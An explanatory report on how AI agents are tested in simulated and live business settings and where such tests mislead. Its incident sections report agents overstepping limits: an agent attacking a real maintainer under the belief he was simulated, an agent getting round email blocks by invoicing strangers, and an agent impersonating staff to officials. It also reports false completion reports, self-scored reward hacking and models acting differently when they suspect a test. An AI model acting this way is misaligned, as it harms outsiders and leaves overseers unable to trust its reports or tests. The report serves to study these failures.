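The fork is most realistic at the start, when nearly everything the agent can see really happened. Petersson says that models cannot tell they are in a simulation during the first few turns. As the run continues, simulated events make up more of the agent's recent history. This is a problem for studying feedback loops, which take time to develop and so grow mostly in the least realistic part of the run. Many short forks from different dates would stay closer to reality than a single long fork, but they would miss slow failures.

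### Situations that the old agent never met

Records of a deployment contain only the situations that the old agent's decisions led to. Suppose a shop's agent refuses every refund, and the company wants to replace it with a more generous one. The records include many annoyed customers, but none who received a refund and came back to buy more, or who learned that refunds were easy and began making false claims. Replaying the complaints would show how often the new agent grants a refund, but not how customers would behave afterward.

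When two agents differ only in how often they make a choice, statistical weighting can help. If the old agent granted refunds in 5% of some type of complaint and the new one would grant them in 50%, each recorded refund can count ten times. In general, the weight for an action a in a situation h is

w = π_new(a | h) / π_old(a | h),

where π is the probability that an agent takes that action. If the old agent never took it, the denominator is zero and there are no records to weight. The café's sales records had the same gap.

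The problem grows with the length of the history. Suppose the new agent would make each recorded decision the same way 80% of the time, independently of the others. It would then have about an 11% chance of reproducing a history of ten decisions, and about a one in 70,000 chance of reproducing a history of fifty. A long record can still be a useful starting point for a test, but it is no longer a sample of the situations the new agent would get into.

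GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are successive versions of one product, so most people probably used them in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. People rarely ask a model for something they know it cannot do, so old conversations contain few such requests.

After a fork, the new agent makes its own decisions, but if it grants a refund and the old agent never did, the records don't show how customers respond, so someone has to invent their response. The company could collect real responses by having the old agent refund a random one in twenty customers who complain. With 1,000 complaints a month, that would be about 50 refunds, and the company could see how those customers behaved afterwards. It still would not learn how customers would behave once everyone knew that the shop gave refunds.

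## Do agents behave differently when they suspect a simulation?

Testing an agent with simulated customers can show how it treats real ones only if it treats both alike. An agent that recognises the simulation might behave better because it expects someone to grade it, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

Researchers separately measure whether an agent can recognise a simulation when asked, whether it raises the possibility itself in its reasoning, and whether it behaves differently when it suspects one, because these don't always occur together. Suppose a simulated customer asks for a refund. The agent may correctly say that the customer is simulated if a tester asks, but never consider this while handling the refund. Or it may handle the refund differently because of a suspicion that it never writes down.

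### What GPT-5.2 recognised

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real ChatGPT conversations with traditional tests and with replays, in which the same model wrote a new reply. They gave a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 each full transcript and asked whether it came from ordinary use or an evaluation. A second copy searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. A third looked for what the researchers call metagaming, which is any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want or whether a shortcut would go unnoticed.

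| Material | Classed as an evaluation when asked | Mentions an alignment test unprompted | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (software problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
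| AIME (competition maths) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Most of the tests were recognizable by their format. The copy that classified the transcripts used exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py as cues. The real conversations that it mistook for evaluations came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A replay keeps what real users typed, so it has few of these cues. The two rates, 5.4% and 5.1%, were so close that the classification barely helped distinguish real conversations from replayed ones. But these were chats with a single new reply, and a longer simulation gives a model more potential cues. OpenAI adds that many of its standard tests also use real conversations and so avoid the problem.

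GPT-5.2 often did not reason about being tested, even when a test was easy to recognise. The maths problems were almost always recognisable as tests, but it reasoned about oversight in only 1.5% of them. The 26.8% average for scheming comes almost entirely from one test of whether the model would sabotage a safety evaluation, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 43.7% of those samples, perhaps because the task itself was about evaluations. It never did so in eight of the other fourteen scheming tests, which were just as easy to recognise.

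Written mentions of being tested are also an unreliable measure of trends in suspicion. In real conversations, a separate grader found such mentions in 10.3 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 2.2 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. The newer model may have suspected tests less often, or it may just have written about its suspicions less.

A monitor read the model's reasoning and actions and scored, from 0 to 100, how much thoughts about oversight had influenced its decisions. The average was 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests, 50.5 in the scheming tests, 9.5 on SWE-Bench and 0.08 in real conversations. These scores rely on the model's written reasoning, which may leave out the real reason for a choice. To get direct evidence, a tester would have to add or remove a cue that suggests a simulation, keep the task the same, and see whether the behaviour changed.

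### A refund for a simulated customer

In one run of Vending-Bench, a customer wanted a refund for a faulty item. According to Petersson, Anthropic's Claude Fable considered not paying because "this person is simulated anyway, so it doesn't hurt anyone".

Fable was right that the customer wasn't real. If it would have paid a real customer, we can learn little from this withheld refund about how it would run a real shop. But if it wanted to keep the money and used the simulation as an excuse, it might find a different excuse in a real shop. Petersson also describes models inventing elaborate justifications for misconduct, which fits the second explanation, but one remark isn't enough to confirm it. Good conduct is just as hard to interpret, because an agent that pays every refund may be honest or may have guessed that somebody will read the transcript.

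How far a simulation can mislead depends on how often the agent suspects it. Let s be the share of decisions in which the agent believes the customer is simulated, and m the share of refunds it withholds overall. Then

m = s·m_sim + (1 − s)·m_real,

where m_sim is the rate for customers it believes are simulated and m_real the rate for those it believes are real. Suppose m is 20%. If the agent suspects a simulation in 5% of decisions, m_real must lie between 15.8% and 21.1%, so the suspicion hardly matters. If it suspects one in half of them, m_real could be anything from 0% to 40%.

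This calculation assumes that the agent decides whether the customer is real before it decides about the refund. If the goal of keeping the money makes the agent more likely to conclude that the customer is simulated, it could reach the same conclusion about real people. A tester who discarded every run in which the agent suspected a simulation would then lose evidence of a real problem.

### Real people taken for part of a test

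In July 2026, an agent made this mistake about a real person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

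The instructions described a competition, so Mythos 5 had good reason to think it was in a test. It mistakenly treated the people it targeted as part of that test, calling them "personas". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute did not yet know how far the agent had believed the scenario was fictional.

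In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this by replaying the incident with simulated tools. They started just before a key step in the attack, using the summary that the agent carries forward when its context fills up. They removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. The agent then continued for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked the agent directly about the maintainer.

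When given about four clarifications that its target was real and unrelated, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section that ordered it not to attack reduced this to 3 runs in 25.

Most of the other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight or absent in the rest.

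Some of the persistence may come from the summary, which still listed parts of the attack among the next steps. The trading experiments showed that an inherited record can strongly steer a model. Repeating the replay with the same facts but no plan would be useful. Even so, an agent that answers correctly when asked and then acts as though it didn't know is a serious problem for anyone who tests agents by interviewing them.

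Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In 12% of its answers it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was invented, although Anthropic had deployed the model that June. In 17% it argued that a real competition would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of the competition. This argument assumes what it was meant to show, that the attack was the intended solution. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that let the agent carry on, and call this motivated reasoning.

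As the attack went on, Mythos 5 also increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers asked it about the maintainer after every turn in the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. Claude Opus 5 judged whether the tool results in these runs connected the maintainer to the test. It found evidence against a connection in 18 runs, evidence for one in a single run, and no evidence either way in six.

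This looks like a feedback loop through the agent's own context, in which each step of the attack strengthens the belief that the agent uses to justify the next step. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the replay was a simulation and the agent may have noticed something artificial. The judge was also asked about a connection to the test, not about realism. Only 9% of runs showed Mythos 5 considering whether its tools were simulated, which is some evidence against the explanation that it noticed something artificial. Replacing its record of the attack with a neutral one of the same length would show whether its own actions were strengthening the belief.

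An agent can also mistake the real world for a simulation because its instructions are wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of the traffic from models in internal use, which would be 7,600 cases in a million.

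An agent that behaves worse when it suspects a simulation will sometimes do so in real use, when it wrongly suspects one. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad conduct as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sound advice for finding failures, but the rate of bad conduct in a simulation is still not a good forecast of the rate outside, because suspicion is likely to be much more common in the simulation.

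### Better behaviour or better detection?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios in which attacking an outsider was possible but out of scope. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 appear to have improved greatly, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. AISI's researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and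 Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

Results may underestimate misconduct if a model suspects an alignment test and holds back, or overestimate it if the model suspects the environment is fake and is more willing to attack people it thinks are invented. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for each of the other models. GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack in real systems. But Mythos 5 attacked more often and rarely made such statements, so a model doesn't need to think its tools are fake to attack.

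Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, found that unclear limits explained much of Astra's behaviour. To the ten scenarios that had most often led it to overstep, they added a rule that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with unsanctioned actions on outside targets fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Disbelief in the environment wouldn't by itself explain such a large drop, since the environment was no more convincing than before.

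### Why long simulations may give themselves away

Every turn of a closed-loop simulation is another chance for the simulator to contradict itself. If the agent notices a contradiction with probability p on each turn, independently of the others, the chance that it has noticed at least one after n turns is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each turn has a 1% chance of a noticeable slip, the chance of at least one is 39% after 50 turns and 87% after 200. Vending-Bench runs take at least 3,000 messages, so one noticeable slip per 1,000 messages would reveal the simulation about 95% of the time. Storing the money and stock in code prevents many contradictions, but it doesn't make the customers or suppliers more lifelike.

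Souly and colleagues found that errors in a simulation revealed the test to the agent, Astra. A language model wrote the results of Astra's tool calls, and Astra found genuine mistakes in them, including a bug in a simulated CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. It also reported mistakes that weren't there, in one case because it had miscounted the characters in a file's fingerprint. More capable agents can check their surroundings more thoroughly, so they can detect a given simulator more easily, but an agent can also suspect a simulation because of an error it only thinks it has found.

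To make the simulation more realistic, the researchers gave the simulator tools for calculations it often got wrong. When Astra pointed out an error, the simulator could also rewind to an earlier point and produce a better result, which removed the discovery from Astra's history. Rewinding only works if the agent mentions what it has noticed, and it makes the finished transcript more convincing than the simulation was on its first attempt.

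The evidence that length itself makes agents suspicious is weaker. Models questioned their tool results less often in the 50-turn replays of the AISI incident than in the scenarios that allowed up to 200 turns, but the replays also drew on records of real events, which may have made them more convincing. Forks fit the same pattern, since models find them hardest to detect in the first few turns. When Petersson asked an agent in a forked store whether it thought it was in a simulation, it replied that it was running a very real store. That is only one answer, from an agent that had a long real history and had just entered the simulation. Asking the same question after a simulated month would be more informative.

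Growing suspicion can also look like drift. If an agent pays every refund until it notices a contradiction and none afterwards, and p is 1%, the average share of refunds withheld across many runs would climb smoothly from almost nothing to 87% by turn 200, although the agent had learned nothing from its profits. To tell the two apart, a tester could copy the agent at regular intervals and question only the copy, as AISI did after each turn, which keeps the question out of the main run. Lining up the runs at the turn when suspicion first appears would show whether the agent's conduct changed before or after it. The Mythos 5 replays suggest that even this order may not establish the cause, because an agent already committed to a course of action may come to believe whatever allows it to continue.

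## What have tests on live systems found?

Customers in a live test are real, so testers don't have to invent rules for how they behave, and the agent is correct if it believes it is dealing with real people. Since 2025, AI companies, startups and university researchers have put agents in charge of vending machines, a café, a shop and small online businesses. Most of these trials ran only once, and staff often stepped in or changed the setup partway through. The trials are therefore weak evidence of what caused a failure or how often it would happen again, though they are good evidence that it can happen.

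### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers online and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. Andon Labs did the physical work for an hourly fee.

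Part of this live test was simulated. The agent's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

The shop lost money. The agent passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send money to an account it had made up. The model is long out of date, but its trouble with discounts is a clear example of feedback through users. Customers asked for discounts, the agent gave out codes, and other customers used those codes to argue their own prices down. One employee questioned offering a 25% employee discount when 99% of the customers were employees. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but went back to offering them within days as customers kept asking.

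On 31 March 2025, the agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it repeatedly tried to email Anthropic's security team. It then recorded in its notes a meeting that never happened, in which security told it that someone had modified it to think it was human as an April Fool's joke. After that, it went back to normal.

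So the agent recovered by believing a second falsehood. A tester who looked only at its behaviour would have seen the problem disappear, even though the notes now contained a false account of it. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode, but mentions that parts of the setup were deceptive. For example, the agent had been told it was using email when it was using Slack. A live test can therefore contain the same kind of contradiction that reveals to an agent that it is in a simulation.

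### A manager running on the same model

Anthropic's follow-up *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and expanded to New York and London. The agent got a customer database, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It could also collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a human had to approve every purchase.

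Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic says one of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them for a new product. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic. However, Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, and its employees were also getting tired of haggling, so it is impossible to tell from the profits how much any one change helped.

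Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second agent running on the same model, which set sales targets and ruled on financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

The manager would have looked successful if only discounts were measured, even if the shop's total losses from discounts and refunds had risen. For example, if the shop had been giving 100 discounts at $2 each and ten refunds at $15 each, they would have cost $350. With 20 discounts and 30 refunds of the same size, they would have cost $490. Anthropic does not publish the real amounts, but it suspects that the business became profitable in spite of the manager. It points out that the two agents shared the same blind spots. A third agent, which designed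 and sold branded merchandise, did better, probably because its job was clearly separate.

When left alone at night, the manager and shopkeeper agents sometimes talked for hours about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, after 12 hours and 47 minutes, they were congratulating each other on $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Each agent's praise became the other's next input, and firmer instructions eventually stopped the loop.

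### Escalation and self-awarded scores

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly intervened. Some of the report's examples come from a business called Vendings and Stuff, which shares its name with the Project Vend shop, so the two accounts are not entirely independent.

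In one case, customers wanted refunds, which only a human could issue, and nobody at Andon Labs answered for about half an hour. The manager agent began writing about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and created many pointless notes and tasks. The FBI run in Vending-Bench had escalated in a similar way, possibly because the simulator left messages unanswered, but real people sometimes don't reply either. Andon Labs reports that such language seems to increase as models interact with themselves and one another, and that in extreme cases they stop using their tools efficiently. It did not run a comparison in which someone answered promptly.

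In another case, a customer asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 to include a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message. During a promotion, the agent sold $50 of store credit for every $1. It accepted a $1,000 order for $50,000 of credit, let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that credit, and rated the deal ten out of ten on both scores. It later asked Andon Labs for help, reporting costs of about $493,000 against $40 in revenue, but still listed the $1,000 as a major cash injection.

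Andon Labs observed that the agent seemed to care far more about the scores than about profit. If so, a customer had given it a new proxy objective that it could raise just by typing a higher number. Each high score stayed in its context as apparent evidence that the promotion was working. This looks like in-context reward hacking, but the agents were also very eager to please when there were no scores. Running the same promotion without them would show whether the scores mattered.

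Follow-up questions can also entrench a false claim. An agent running on GPT-5 falsely said it had a script for filling Amazon shopping carts. When asked for more detail, it described how the script worked, then gave its name, then listed its inputs. When threatened with replacement or shutdown, it said it would stop using the script, but it never admitted that the script didn't exist.

### Orders and rules that an agent forgot

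Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000 and an agent running on Gemini. The agent could apply for permits and gave the baristas instructions over Slack. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), the café had made only $5,700 in sales by mid-May and had spent more than $16,000 of its budget, including some setup costs.

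The agent bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a handful of employees. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that the agent forgot its past orders once they had left its context window.

Restocking normally corrects itself, because a full shelf leads to a smaller order. If the agent knows what is on the shelf only from its memory of past orders, losing that memory breaks this feedback loop, and the agent buys the same goods again. Better judgement about how many gloves a café needs would not fully solve the problem, since an agent without feedback could place a sensible order every week and still end up with far too many.

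Some of the agent's strange purchases came from mistakes about cooking and the premises, not from memory failures. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of an order for 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, the agent bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. Giving the agent a permanent list of its past orders and seeing which strange purchases stopped would help separate the two causes.

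Memory lapses continued after Andon Labs changed the AI model running the café. Nextgov reports that the agent booked a 150-person event and forgot to mention it, and resigned a chess game because it could not remember where the pieces were. By November, the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the agent's model fees matched or exceeded the café's revenue, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

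The agent running the San Francisco shop had more money and a similar problem. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a three-year lease, a $100,000 budget, a company card and an instruction to open a store and make a profit. It chose the stock, hours and prices, hired the staff, and watched the shop through security cameras.

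The agent also wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent gave warnings and arranged training for months but took no contractual action. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and to consider whether the employee was still a good fit. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, the agent first recommended a formal warning and later decided on dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

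The policy was in storage the whole time, so a better archive would not have helped unless something prompted the agent to look there. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same weakness in Vending-Bench, where it wrote long daily summaries and never retrieved them. Human prompting also affected the result at the shop. Andon Labs chose when to raise the matter and suggested the question, so the dismissal is poor evidence of how the agent would manage people on its own. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the company itself called it "a single event".

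When the agent did get feedback, it sometimes overreacted. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that the agent saw a worker using a phone during a quiet hour and tightened the handbook's rules on phones in response. The handbook and cameras form a feedback loop, since the rules change how staff behave and the agent then watches that behavior. Nobody has reported what happened after the rule changed.

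The shop's balance had fallen to $61,200 by the time of the dismissal. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that the agent was running on Claude Fable 5.2 by December, so comparing its early and late results would also mean comparing two models.

### Tasks reported as complete

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents for the paper *Agents of Chaos*. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, all using OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging, memory and tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command and edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. This setup was less restrictive than OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against giving untrusted people access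 to an agent.

A researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email about it. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After more pressure, it offered what it called a "nuclear" option, asked twice for confirmation, and announced that it had reset the account. It had actually disabled its own local email program, so it could no longer read its mail, and it had not properly checked whether the secret was gone. In other cases, agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

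A false report like this can become a self-confirming mistake. These agents kept daily logs and a long-term memory file, so an agent that recorded a deletion it had not made could later read the record, assume the job was done and never check. The study documented false reports but did not test whether they later misled the agents. A tester could find out by correcting the log entry in a copy of the agent and seeing whether the copy went back to finish the job.

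A simpler loop appeared during setup. The researchers told the agents to check their email and respond when appropriate, but the agents kept replying to messages they had already answered. The researchers first asked them to devise a way to keep track, and finally told them to reply only to unread messages. That worked better because the mail system, unlike the agents, reliably records which messages are unread.

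People started most of the agents' actions and often had to restart failed jobs, so the study provides little evidence of how the agents would behave alone. The researchers did not try to estimate failure rates. They argue, correctly, that a single example is enough to prove a weakness exists, but one example doesn't show how worrying that weakness is.

### Fifteen businesses that lost money

The MMM-Bench trial, described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), began on 30 November 2026 and lasted 77 hours. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agents could create sub-agents. The agents were not allowed to contact strangers to sell to them. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24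 hours, and sell something that customers could not get by asking a chatbot.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists each business's result. The averages and ranges below are calculated from those results. The last row is hypothetical.

| Model | Sales | Average profit per business | Best and worst business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 | −$18, −$254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 | −$95, −$503 |
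| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 | −$130, −$311 |
| An agent that did nothing | 0 | $0 | $0, $0 |

Because the benchmark ranks models by average profit, Astra came first without selling anything. It still lost money, so an agent that never started would have ranked higher. The losses exclude the cost of running the models. Fable earned $698, mostly from same-day funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but spent far more.

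Astra reasoned that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Andon Labs thought this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. Astra had little data because it spent only $65 per business on advertising, and all twelve sales in the trial came through Google ads. It also turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour rule too strictly. Its caution, like the café's opening hours, kept it from testing its conclusion.

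A rough calculation shows that Astra could have learned little. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into sales, so its 11 sales imply about 650 clicks. Its five businesses spent about $1,711 in total, or at most $2.60 per click. At that price, $65 buys 25 clicks. A business that converted visitors as well as Fable's did would still have about a 65% chance of selling nothing from 25 clicks. Five such businesses would have about a 12% chance of making no sales between them.

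Astra may still have been right. Fable's clicks brought in only about $1.07 each, so buying more would probably have lost more money. At the 4% conversion rate that Faisal gives as typical for businesses run by people, the same clicks would have produced about $1,650 in revenue, almost enough to cover Fable's costs. An agent might be able to raise its conversion rate from 1.7% to 4% by learning from its early customers, but 77 hours leaves time for only about three rounds of ordering and delivery. Late refunds and repeat customers would hardly appear in that time.

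Changing the score alone would not solve this. Ranking by sales would reward an agent for acquiring customers at a loss. A fixed daily fee would not change the ranking, because every business would pay it. A longer trial that reported sales, advertising and profit each week would show whether an agent was learning, or at least whether a cautious agent's caution was still justified as new evidence came in.

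The trial also had some human involvement, although Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help. Faisal also reports that Astra filed 21 requests for help and that Gemini completed tasks the other models sent to a person. Gemini's greater independence came partly from inventing answers. It twice entered a made-up birth date on a sign-up form, which Fable refused to do.

### From blocked emails to invoices

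Bottleneck Labs, a startup that tests autonomous agents, gave an agent control of an existing phone app for 24 hours (*GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*). The agent had $350, an unlocked computer and an instruction to grow the business as much as possible. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, and revenue was zero. The agent kept searching for a way to reach new customers.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a larger trial. Seven models each got $300, a computer, a bank account, card payments and an email address for 72 hours, with the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Together they sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. Almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time, one for more than 40 hours without a break.

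The agent running on Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked public code for problems. It emailed free reports to the code's owners until it hit its email provider's limit. It then bought a subscription to a second provider and sent another 113 emails before that provider blocked it too. Next, it found that the payment company Stripe emails anyone who receives an invoice, and that these emails would not count towards its limits. It sent 50 invoices, ranging from $49 to $599 and totaling $12,350, to people who had not ordered anything.

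The feedback reached the agent each time, but the agent treated each block as a delivery problem to get around, when a person might have wondered why two companies had stopped its emails. Each workaround was more intrusive than the last, since a bill is harder for a stranger to ignore than a free report. The agent did consider whether the invoices were too aggressive, but decided they were legitimate because the recipients had already had a free report. The behavior was not unique to one model, as Grok 4.5 also turned to invoices after hitting its own limit, for a total of $81.

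Grok's main business was rewriting CVs. Grok collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers' posts on the forum Hacker News. Some recipients wrote back telling it to stop, and one complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. These complaints should have ended the loop sooner, but Bottleneck Labs does not establish whether Grok read them before sending more.

The prompt probably contributed. It called for making money immediately, set no limits on how to do so, and gave each agent three days. Repeating the trial with one added sentence forbidding unsolicited messages would show how much of the behaviour came from the missing rule. MMM-Bench had such a rule, and its published results mention no spam, but it used different models and a different platform, so it cannot show whether the rule made the difference.

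### What the safeguards stopped

| Safeguard | Where | What it stopped | What it did not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Café, shop, online businesses | Larger losses for the company | $12,350 of invoices from an agent with $300 |
| Human approval of purchases | Office vending machines | An order for $5 MacBooks | Discounts, refunds and promises |
| Human review of an email | Office vending machines | A business proposal to MIT | Messages to customers on Slack |
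| Ban on contacting strangers | MMM-Bench | No breach reported | False birth dates, rash promises |
| Shutdown and voided invoices | Bottleneck Labs | Payment of the invoices | The emails, which had already arrived |

A spending cap protects the company running the test, but it doesn't limit what an agent asks other people to pay or what it promises them. Qwen's invoices, for example, totaled 41 times its starting money.

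Requiring human approval for purchases worked well against mistakes that would have led to a purchase. In one vending deployment, people created Slack profiles identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded the agent to resell them MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could identify people only by name, so it couldn't tell the impostors from the employee, but a human had to place the order and didn't. Purchase approval doesn't protect goods the agent already has. When Anthropic handed the shopkeeper agent to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

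Andon Labs also had other models read the agents' messages and report anything suspicious. To save money, the company showed these monitors only short stretches of text, often too little to judge whether a claim was true. Slow failures are hard to catch this way because no single stretch contains one, so the company occasionally gave longer records to a reasoning model.

Every safety intervention also changes the feedback loop. If a reviewer blocks a bad order without telling the agent, the agent never has to deal with unsold goods. If the reviewer explains the refusal, the agent gets better feedback than it would alone. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal could offset a stream of exploitative requests. Such a reminder lowers g in the earlier equation, so the tester is then measuring g for an agent with a helpful supervisor. Testers can reduce this distortion by counting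 blocked actions as failures and recording every reminder with its date.

### Harm to people outside the tests

The people who worked in the café and the shop had some protection. Andon Labs employed them directly, with guaranteed pay, and Fortune (2026) reports that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. Anthropic's employees knew they were dealing with an experiment, and many enjoyed trying to trick the agent. Suppliers, officials and strangers with published email addresses had not agreed to take part.

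The café's agent often sent its suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel orders it had got wrong. It applied to the police for outdoor seating with its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police had to send the application back. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that it also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an employee's name, because it expected officials to answer a human faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did so again under another employee's name.

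In the Bottleneck Labs trials, job seekers and programmers received the spam, and some were also billed. The company voided the invoices and disabled the accounts. Revenue was zero, so nobody seems to have paid. But the company halted Qwen only after people had complained, so in effect it relied partly on the recipients to detect the problem. The UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test, which also reached real people by mistake, depended on someone noticing afterwards too.

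Willison argues that taking up people's time in this way is unethical and that a human should approve any outgoing action that affects others. Andon Labs replies, in effect, that the café exists to reveal failures before agents run businesses without supervision. That is a good reason to run the café, but it does little to justify letting the agent email the police without review. If a reviewer had held back the sketch, it would still have been evidence of the agent's mistake.

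Using a reviewer would mean losing the replies that feedback tests need. One way around this is for the testers to reply themselves, as in the first phase of Project Vend, where Andon Labs answered as the wholesaler and no outside supplier had to deal with the agent. A café could go further and pay a few real suppliers to take part, with the right to ignore or report anything unreasonable. Their answers would be less natural than those of suppliers who didn't know about the test, but they would have agreed to read the emails.

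## How can a test's forecast be checked against real deployment?

A live trial can show whether a simulation's prediction came true only if the tester has stated what the simulation predicted. A test may support the claim that a failure can happen, that one agent is safer than another, or that a failure will occur at a given rate, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
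|---|---|---|
| The failure can happen | Agent A can invent a rival supplier's offer | One confirmed case, in a situation that could arise in real use |
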